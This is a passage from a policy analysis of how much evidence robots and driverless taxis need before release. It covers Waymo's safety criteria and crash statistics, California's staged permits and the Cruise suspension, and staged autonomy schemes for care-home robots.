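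A rule about the maker's aims might work better. Ethical guidelines from China's science ministry tell developers not to optimise for longer use or deeper emotional attachment, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. An inspector could check what a company rewards its software for without watching anyone at home. A company could still evade the rule by optimising for subscription renewals, since attached users are more likely to renew, so the inspector would have to look for indirect measures too.

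#### The industry's part in the standard

El Comercio reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the standard. UBTech has an obvious interest in the result. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* reports that in June the company unveiled lifelike companions with silicone skin that can reproduce and recognise more than 20 emotional expressions and states, with premium versions priced at about $137,000. A strict definition of "excessive" could destroy that market, while a loose one would let UBTech advertise that its robots meet a national standard.

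Manufacturers also have a formal role in China's wider standards work. In 2025, the ministry proposed a 65-member committee to oversee humanoid standards and named Unitree's founder and a co-founder of AgiBot as deputy chairs, according to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025). Manufacturers' knowledge is useful because a regulator may not know how a robot's emotional mode works or whether one button can turn it off. But they shouldn't decide how much attachment is acceptable without psychiatrists, care workers and others who have no robots to sell.

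Two earlier cases suggest that restrictions like these can change products. Eastern Eye reports that China banned minors from virtual romantic relationships in AI companion apps in July, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. HokMind, a Chinese company that makes very realistic humanoids, went further, although no mandatory standard required it to. According to 72news.ru, it left flexible sensors out of its robots' skin so that nobody would use the robots specifically for sex. The robots can still talk, and conversation alone may make someone dependent.

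## How much evidence to require before release

Few capabilities should always be refused. For the rest, someone has to decide how safe the robot must be and what evidence would show that it is. Driverless taxis are the best case to learn from, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and their American operators have to report crashes.

### Standards of acceptable safety

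A decision-maker can require a robot to be as safe as a competent person doing the same job, safer on balance than what it replaces, or free of unreasonable risk. Industry and regulatory standards currently define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues note in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), approval guidelines from the driverless-taxi company Waymo.

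The three standards can give different answers about the same robot. Suppose a town is considering replacing its drivers with robot cars, and expects the following injuries each year (the figures are invented):

| People injured | Present drivers | Robot cars | Drivers who always paid attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| On foot | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

The robot cars are safer on balance, since they would injure 30 fewer people. They are less safe than a competent driver, who would injure 40 fewer. Whether their risk is unreasonable depends on why injuries to pedestrians rise by half. If the cars fail to see people in dark clothing and a better sensor would fix that, releasing them without the sensor is hard to defend, even if they reduce injuries overall.

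A robot can also do something dangerous without affecting its crash record. In January a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus whose stop arms were extended, after a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. Nobody crashed, and six vehicles in all passed the bus, according to the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The taxi did what other traffic on that street did, but a competent driver would have stopped. Autonomous Vehicle International counts at least 19 illegal passes in Austin since the start of the school year. The January pass happened even though Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct the software.

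The competent-person standard is also difficult to apply, because someone has to describe the competent person. Waymo uses a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard. After one of its taxis hit a child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, Waymo said that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The Robot Report points out that this claim is hard to verify because Waymo hasn't released a video. The NTSB is investigating the crash.

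### What a run without accidents proves

Companies often offer a clean record as evidence of safety. A short calculation gives the worst accident rate that such a record leaves open.

Suppose a robot completes n trials without an accident, and let p be the chance of an accident on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of p for which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

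(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the clean run can't show that. In the Siemens tests described earlier, a humanoid lost communications 12 times and stayed upright every time. The rule puts the upper bound at 3/12, or 25% (the exact figure is 22%), so the robot might still fall about once in every five times it loses communications.

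For driving, each mile can count as a trial. A car that covers 100,000 miles without a crash may still average up to 3 crashes per 100,000 miles. According to national figures that Waymo cites, American drivers are involved in about 0.33 police-reported crashes over that distance, so a car with this clean record could still crash nine times as often as people do. A mileage threshold, such as those California sets, would have to be about 900,000 miles for a clean run to show that a car crashes no more often than the average driver.

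Deaths take far longer. At a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average in 2024, the calculation is:

3 ÷ (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million miles without a death

The average fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. The required test distance grows as people drive more safely, so this drop raises it to about 273 million miles.

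It is also a test that most good cars would fail. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the required distance rises to roughly 430 million miles.

Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If a car's true death rate is 10% below the human average, it must drive about 22 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it is better at all, because over shorter distances random variation could easily explain the difference. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes a 2016 RAND study that put the distance needed to demonstrate safety at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

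All this assumes that the car stays the same. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since one bad update could make a safe car dangerous. If they did so strictly, no car that gets regular updates would finish a test based on deaths. Waymo instead carries over data from earlier versions where the driving behaviour is still relevant. This is reasonable for a small fix to the map display, but much less reasonable for a new way of detecting pedestrians. An outsider can't easily tell which kind of update it was.

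### Evidence that arrives sooner

Minor accidents happen more often than deaths, so a tester can measure them much sooner. Waymo publishes human crash rates for the cities where it operates, which the 3/n rule turns into distances:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
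| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national average) | 0.011 | 273 million |

The same method works indoors. In the earlier hot-tea example, carers scald a resident once every two years, and the robot would pass close to residents 4,380 times a year. To show that it scalds people no more often than the carers do, the robot would need about 26,000 close passes without a scald, which would take six years and put residents at risk. If half the spills near a resident land on them, as assumed earlier, the robot matches the carers if it spills on no more than one trip in 4,380. Showing that takes about 13,000 trips without a spill. Ten robots could do this in 22 days by each carrying cold water around an empty building 60 times a day.

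The shortcut depends on an assumption about how minor events lead to serious ones. Spills may be more common near people, for example because the robot brakes suddenly when someone steps out. Robots might also have a different mix of accidents from people, with fewer scrapes but an occasional disaster that no person would cause. In San Francisco in 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb, which no one could have predicted from a record of minor bumps.

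In scenario tests, engineers stage rare dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. They set up a conflict, such as a cyclist swerving out from behind a van, and run it many times on a track or in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

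This is useful evidence about the crashes that kill people now, but weaker evidence about new kinds of crash. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or give up are routine for people. A library of human crashes would leave out most of those situations. Simulations also depend on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves. So testers need real driving to find situations they hadn't thought of, and they need simulation to repeat each one more often than it would occur on the road.

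### Safety cases and Waymo's twelve criteria

Someone has to explain how so many kinds of partial evidence add up. A safety case does this through a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tea robot, the main claim might be that it will scald residents no more often than carers do. Smaller claims would support it, such as that the cups stay in their compartment and that the robot stops for people, each backed by test results. A good safety case also lists what could make a claim false, such as the compartment's latch loosening after a year of washing.

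Waymo's safety case is built around the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe. The company reviews them before it releases a new combination of hardware and software:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether the planned fixes are finished |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
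| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and the risk from any that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as the attentive-driver model |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that someone has to retrieve |
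| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause grave injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed every risk that remains above "very low", and resolved it on time |
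| Field safety | New dangers in cars already on the road, with power to suspend the service |

Several of these criteria cover dangers that an average crash rate would hide. The separate criterion for vulnerable road users would detect the rise in pedestrian injuries in the invented town. Impeded progress matters because a stationary car can do harm without hitting anyone. In December 2025, many Waymo taxis froze during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked major junctions.

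Four of the criteria (system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety) measure both how the car drives and whether staff have done their work properly. Staff work is worth checking because a car may drive well in tests that left out half the hazards. But complete paperwork doesn't prove that the car is safe.

#### Who decides, and what happens when the evidence conflicts

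Each criterion has an expert owner who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers and technical leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. The Board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target once a release has missed it.

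When the results conflict, the committee and the Board use their judgment. Favarò and colleagues write that "no criterion dominates the others" and that there is no formal order of priority, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That seems right, since there is no agreed way to weigh a hacking risk against a blocked junction.

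The Board can also approve a limited release. It can leave dense fog out of the operating domain, cap the fleet's total mileage or give more of the mileage to cities the company understands better. A poor result on one criterion may therefore lead to a smaller release instead of a refusal.

The weakness is that an outsider can't check the outcome. The paper doesn't disclose the targets, so a reader can't tell how bad a score for pedestrians would have to be before good scores elsewhere could no longer offset it. Waymo wrote the criteria for its own use and later generalised them for other companies. Everyone in the three tiers works for Waymo, as does the extra reviewer who checks the safety case for bias, though the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests.

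Favarò and colleagues say that the criteria alone aren't sufficient, and that industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, which announced the paper, adds that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. A hospital could copy the separation of roles and the practice of setting targets in advance. It should also publish its targets and name the failures that no other result can offset, such as a lifting robot sometimes letting go of a patient.

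### Waymo's crash record

Waymo tries to predict safety in its approval process, and its crash record helps show whether those predictions were right. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average drivers covering the same distance in the same places, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or roughly 3 serious crashes instead of 58. There were also 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, so each of these groups shared in the overall gain.

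The benchmark comes from police reports in the same counties and leaves out motorways. Waymo adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. Waymo also corrects for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

An outside study supports the same conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined roughly the first 50 million driverless miles by Waymo for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'.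 Choosing which crashes to keep required judgment, and the mileage figures still came from Waymo.

The results are less consistent across cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is a 90% reduction. The two studies count different crashes and use different benchmarks. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busier streets its taxis use. Austin showed a 4% increase, but from very few crashes.

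#### What the critics say

Some critics question whether the comparison is fair. Liu says that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Excluding motorways from the benchmark only partly corrects for this, because people also drive on fast main roads. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so fewer people are in its cars to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82% too. That is a good answer for crashes in general, but the empty seats probably still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

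Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that nobody can judge the software without knowing how often remote staff help it. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice, but a regulator can't tell from that finding how much of the safety record depends on the staff. This matters if the company plans to have each staff member look after more cars.

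The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so taxis that beat it are safer on balance but may still be less safe than a competent driver. Teoh and colleagues say a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe", and Waymo likewise says its crash figures aren't meant to settle what is safe enough.

Taxi drivers might be a fairer comparison, since robotaxis will replace them first. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* summarises a study claiming that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire drivers but more severe ones. The researchers have since retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on an article by Nessen (2026). Waymo says that no public data would support a proper comparison with taxis, so it is still unclear whether its cars are safer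 than taxi drivers.

Waymo's record is still too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. By January, its cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in one of them, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this gives Waymo a higher death rate than average drivers. But average drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and equally safe cars would have two or more about 40% of the time. The national rate also counts each death once, even when two cars are involved, so it is lower than the rate at which individual cars are in fatal crashes.

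Koopman thinks Waymo must drive much further before anyone can judge its effect on deaths, and his estimates have ranged from one to two billion miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it has withdrawn a claim that it was already reducing them, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

A different objection is that pleasant, convenient robotaxis will increase driving, and so cause more crashes even if each mile is safer. Waymo answers that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but that calculation isn't quite right, because the effect depends on how many human-driven miles Waymo replaces. If a Waymo mile causes 18% as many injury crashes as a human-driven mile, injury crashes rise whenever 100 Waymo miles replace fewer than 18 human-driven ones. That could happen if most passengers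 would otherwise have walked or taken the bus, but not if most would have driven or taken a taxi.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring more evidence means that people go on getting hurt in the old way while the tests continue. In 2017 RAND modelled the choice between releasing driverless cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, early release prevented more harm. The model is now mostly of historical interest for robotaxis, since it came three years before Waymo opened its service to the public, but the same argument will come up for nearly every useful robot.

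Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads, and that robot cars could take over a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 20 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 180. If the 90% safer cars will arrive in ten years either way, releasing the 10% safer cars now would save 200 lives before then.

The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but two of them are doubtful. One is that early release won't delay the better cars. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash involving Uber in 2018 and another involving Cruise in 2023 were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. In the example, a backlash that delayed the better cars by just over a year would cancel out all 200 lives saved.

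It also assumes somebody knows the early cars are 10% safer. Proving that from deaths alone would take about 22 billion miles of driving, and nobody has driven that far before release. The cars might equally be 10% more dangerous, and releasing them would then cause 200 extra deaths. The case for early release is much stronger when the expected improvement is large, because a large improvement shows up quickly in minor crashes.

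Early release can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. A passenger can decline to get into a robotaxi, but a pedestrian, like the woman under the Cruise car, can't avoid every street it uses. Supporters of early release can fairly reply that pedestrians didn't agree to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that the people who die during a delay didn't agree to wait.

Consent is therefore a good reason to require evidence for each group at risk and not only for the total, though it doesn't settle the matter for either side. A company should be able to show that pedestrians will be no worse off, particularly if its customers get most of the benefit. Waymo's figures now support that claim for pedestrian injuries in the cities where it operates. A new company can't rely on Waymo's figures, and IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies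 don't publish how far their cars drive.

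## Releasing a capability in stages and taking it back

In a staged release, a company or regulator widens the use of a capability step by step, and the robot has to pass a test before each step. This limits the harm the robot can do while evidence about it comes in from ordinary use. Some of the evidence has to come from ordinary use, because no robotaxi company can drive 273 million miles before it carries its first passenger.

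### What makes a stage more than a delay

Suppose a firm wants to run 300 delivery robots on a town's pavements. (The figures are invented.) The council could allow ten robots on five streets for three months. If each robot makes 20 trips a day and passes five people on each trip, the council can learn from about 90,000 encounters, whereas it would learn nothing by making the firm wait six months. Before the trial, the council decides to count how often a robot forces someone to step into the road, and to send the robots back to the university campus if this happens more than nine times.

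This plan has limited exposure, a measured outcome, a threshold fixed beforehand and a way to withdraw the capability. Limited exposure matters most if the robots turn out to perform badly. If they force someone into the road once in every 1,000 encounters, this will happen 90 times in the three-month trial, whereas it would have happened 2,700 times with 300 robots over the same period.

The ability to reverse a release is the easiest part to lose. If local shops have dismissed their couriers by the end of the trial, the council will find it hard to withdraw the robots, whatever the count is. The council should also avoid making several changes at once. If it doubles the number of robots and opens the narrow streets of the old town to them in the same week, and the count then rises, it won't know which change to reverse.

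### California's three permits

California has turned this idea into law for driverless vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. A manufacturer has to obtain three permits in order:

| Permit | Who is in the driver's seat | Test miles before the next permit (light vehicle) | Test miles before the next permit (heavy truck) |
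|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Deployment | Nobody | No further permit | No further permit |

Members of the public may ride during testing, but only for free. The test miles have to cover the entire intended operating domain, so a company can't drive them all on one quiet road. A truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of each phase's 500,000 test miles in other states.

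These thresholds set the amount of testing, but the rules don't require the miles to be free of crashes. The company reports its crashes, sudden braking and the times its cars got stuck, and the DMV then decides whether the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington points out that the rules don't define that term.

Even 50,000 miles without a crash would be little evidence that a car is safe, since a car that crashed five times as often as human drivers do would still have a 44% chance of driving that far without one. California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Test miles are still useful for finding situations the engineers hadn't thought of.

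Most of the proof therefore has to come from the safety case, which manufacturers must now submit. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires evidence on equipment faults, dangers that arise when everything works as designed, the AI, cybersecurity, and how the company runs its fleet. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. This is much stricter than the federal approach. Covington notes that the national road safety regulator only encourages companies to publish self-assessments, and doesn't approve or comment on them.

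### The seven changes that need a new approval

A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again before it makes certain changes. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven:

1. operating at a different autonomy level on the SAE scale
2. driving on a new type of road
3. raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour
4. driving in a new geographic area
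5. removing a restriction on the permit, such as one on heavy rain
6. adding a new make or model of vehicle
7. changing the days or hours of operation

For a light vehicle, the application requires an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles, half as many as each of the original phases.

Software updates aren't on the list of changes that need approval, so a company can replace the program that detects pedestrians without applying, even though it needs approval to start running on Sundays. The speed rule also leaves a large gap, because it covers only increases of more than 15 miles an hour. A company can raise a car's top speed from 35 to 50 miles an hour without approval, although a crash at the higher speed involves about twice as much energy.

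The DMV has a reason to leave software out. Companies update it often, sometimes to fix a danger, and waiting for approval would keep the dangerous version on the road. The rules require manufacturers to make updates that improve safety. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys functions that it didn't disclose in its application. That may catch an entirely new function after its release, but probably not a worse version of an old one. As a compromise, the DMV could let companies install urgent fixes immediately, and require them to report any major change to how the car perceives or avoids people, along with their own test results.

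### Two regulators and one expansion

Waymo recently asked to serve new parts of California and to add a new vehicle, the Ojai, both changes of the kind on this list. The DMV approved both on November 21, 2025, under the earlier rules. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which Waymo applied for in January with *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

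The DMV considers whether the car drives safely, and the CPUC reviews a passenger safety plan. Waymo's new plan describes, among other things, how a rider reports an urgent problem and how staff send a replacement car if a trip is interrupted.

The CPUC also lets anyone object within 20 days. Nobody objected to Waymo's 2025 expansion to San José and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, and the commission received 23 letters of support (CPUC, 2025). Approval took 54 days, though Waymo's later letter gives an earlier approval date. In 2026, San Diego's public transit agency and its taxi advisory committee both protested a later Waymo request, according to Waymo's reply to them. The commission then suspended the request for further staff review, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. It approved the request on August 14, 198 days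 after Waymo applied (CPUC, 2026).

Nearly nine months passed between the two agencies' approvals. The wait allowed the protesters to be heard, but it helped test the cars only to the extent that Waymo kept driving and measuring in the new cities.

The approval lets Waymo operate across 18 counties and more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Within that area, the operating domain includes all road types, speed limits, hours of the day, rain, and fog, and excludes only widespread snow or ice. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego while it continued to test in Sacramento.

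The regulators set the outer limit, and the company chooses the smaller stages inside it. This makes some sense because Waymo knows far more than the state about how its cars perform in a new city. But the public has no way to know what result in San Diego would make Waymo postpone Sacramento.

### Taking permission back

A California deployment permit stays valid until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it, so somebody has to notice a problem and act.

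The quickest measure is an emergency exclusion zone. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, for example around a burning building, and the company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave and stay away. A car that has frozen, as many Waymo taxis did during San Francisco's power cut, can't drive itself out, so companies must also answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and have staff who can let those workers move the car.

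For longer-lasting problems, the DMV can restrict a permit by reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours, or by requiring the company to put a test driver back in the car. These partial measures are valuable because a regulator that can only close a whole service may hesitate too long.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit. It can act immediately in some cases, such as when a company has misrepresented safety information, when the driving software is under an open federal recall, or when there is an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The company can have a hearing within 21 days of requesting it, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. To get its permit back, the company has to satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

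California's rules may change. Covington reports that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge them in court. Sidley describes a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would stop states from restricting a driverless system once its manufacturer has developed a safety case. If the bill covers California's permits, a company could skip the stages by writing a safety case, which is now only one part of the process.

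#### How Cruise lost its permits

California had used both restriction and suspension before, against the robotaxi company Cruise. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. Halving a fleet roughly halves the crashes a fault will cause, but it doesn't make the remaining cars any safer.

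On October 2, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, then pulled over to get out of traffic with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit to test with a driver. Taking back a capability should work this way, by returning the company to the last stage at which a person could have prevented the harm.

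The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, perhaps partly because it didn't at first know what had happened. It said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they had meant to deceive anyone. A regulator can't withdraw a capability promptly if it relies on the company to report the harm and the company leaves out the worst part.

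The new rules only partly fix this. They require each car to record at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but in the Cruise crash the crucial seconds came after it. The DMV can demand more video if it knows to ask.

The crash also shows that a safety manoeuvre needs its own testing. Cruise's car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually the right thing for a damaged car to do, and California's rules still require companies to explain how a failing car will get clear of traffic.

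Cruise never reopened its driverless service after the DMV's suspension, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. A company that expects a suspension to become permanent may be tempted to hide bad news, which is another reason to use small restrictions early.

### One robot, one task, one site

California gives one permit for a company's whole fleet. Eide and Holt would instead require separate permission for each robot, task and site. Their company, Wybe Labs, proposes this scheme, called the Levels of Earned Autonomy, and would presumably gain if hospitals and care homes adopted it.

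Their main example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts with provisional permission to work at A2, where a person supervises each task. To earn A3, where it works more independently, it must meet four conditions at that home:

- at least 400 hours of supervised work
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of something the robot did
- correct use of its fallback routine at least 98% of the time
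- no unresolved near miss or injury

When something goes wrong, the robot follows its fallback routine. It secures whatever it is holding, announces the problem, withdraws to a safe place, notifies the person responsible and waits.

#### Testing the 400-hour threshold

A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. But 400 hours is too short to show that a robot meets the limit. Even if nobody has to intervene at all, the 3/n rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, which is three times the limit. With one intervention, the bound rises to about 1.2. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.25, the robot would need:

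3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 hours without an intervention

The longer test is much better at rejecting bad robots, but it also rejects many good ones:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing: at most one in 400 hours | Chance of passing: none in 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 30% |
| 0.25 (the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.01% |

Under the proposed test, a robot that needs help three times as often as the limit allows has a one-in-five chance of passing. The stricter test would almost never pass that robot, but it would also fail a robot comfortably within the limit 70% of the time. Improving both results would require more hours of testing. A test that allowed two interventions in about 2,500 hours would be just as strict about the limit and would pass 54% of the robots in the top row.

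Hours accumulate slowly when each site has to collect its own. The lunch-tray robot described earlier works two hours a day, so it would need 200 days to reach 400 hours and more than three years to reach 2,500. Ten homes that pooled their records could reach 2,500 hours in about four months. The scheme as written doesn't provide for pooling, but the homes could reasonably share evidence about faults in the robot itself, such as a gripper that slips, while each ran a shorter test with its own floors, doorways and residents.

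The 98% requirement has a similar weakness. If something goes wrong ten times and the robot follows its routine every time, it scores 100%, but its true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The number of interventions also depends on the supervisors. A carer who is tired of following the robot around has a reason to wait longer before stepping in, and to blame a resident rather than the robot when she does step in. The home could reduce this problem by having an outsider review a sample of the recordings.

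#### Permission that lapses automatically

Under the scheme, a robot that stops meeting the conditions of its permission automatically drops one autonomy level. A minor injury or a near miss suspends the permission. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. In California, by contrast, the DMV "may" suspend a permit in such cases but doesn't have to.

Automatic rules prevent a manager from making excuses for a robot she has come to rely on. But they also discourage honest reporting, because a carer who writes down a near miss loses the robot's help that same day. A home might get better records if a first near miss led to closer supervision while someone investigated, and only an injury or a repeated near miss led to automatic suspension.

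### When the approved robot changes

Test results describe a robot as it was when it was tested, and few robots stay the same after passing. The litigator writing on Mondaq says that Figure's latest humanoid learns in real time, and asks which design a court should judge if the robot's behaviour has changed since its owner bought it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trust in a robot, T0 to T5, and reserves the highest for robots that remain trustworthy through controlled changes.

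Eide and Holt deal with this by limiting a robot's autonomy according to how it learns:

| How the robot changes | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|
| Not at all | A4 |
| Only through tested updates | A4 |
| By learning at its own site | A3 |
| By learning from the whole fleet | A2, unless each site controls its updates |

The order is sensible because a lesson shared across a fleet can introduce the same mistake in every robot on the same day. The exact levels are a matter of judgment. A robot that learns only which corridor is quietest hardly needs as strict a limit as one that learns how hard to grip.

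A buyer could ask which parts of the evidence the change affects. Suppose the tea-carrying robot has completed its 13,000 trips without a spill. If an update gives it a new voice, that record still holds. If the update changes how it brakes, the home should repeat the spill test, which would take ten robots another 22 days. If nobody can tell what the update changes, as may happen when a company retrains one large network, the home has to assume the whole record is in doubt.

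#### European machinery and American medical devices

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, covers changes made after a machine is on the market. A change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs certain new protective measures. The change can be physical or digital, so a software update can qualify. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer, including a new safety assessment.

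If a care home fitted its robot with a stronger gripper that could crush a hand, and had to add a guard wired into the robot's safety controls, the home would become responsible for the robot as if it had built it. A private owner who did the same to a robot for personal use would be exempt, although guests could get hurt just as badly. If the original manufacturer had planned for the gripper, the change wouldn't be a substantial modification. The manufacturer should already have assessed it, and for most machines it makes that assessment itself.

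Under American law, a medical device manufacturer has been able since December 2022 to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA says the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

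For example, a hospital robot might use AI to judge whether a patient is about to fall, and the FDA might regulate it as a medical device. The plan might let the company retrain the AI on data from new hospitals if the new version detects at least 95% of falls in a fixed set of test recordings and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company couldn't use the plan to start selling the robot for a different purpose.

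Both systems distinguish planned changes from unplanned ones, but the FDA sees the plan and its thresholds beforehand, while under the European rule the manufacturer often decides what counts as planned. The American method is therefore closer to staged release. However, it depends on the company knowing what it will want to change, which suits an AI with one job much better than a household robot that might learn many different tasks. Most robots also aren't medical devices, so the FDA wouldn't normally review them, even one that carries lunch trays in a hospital.

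A buyer can use the American idea without a regulator. The care home's contract could list the updates the supplier may install freely, those that must first pass an agreed test, and those that need a new capability request.

### Release as a social experiment

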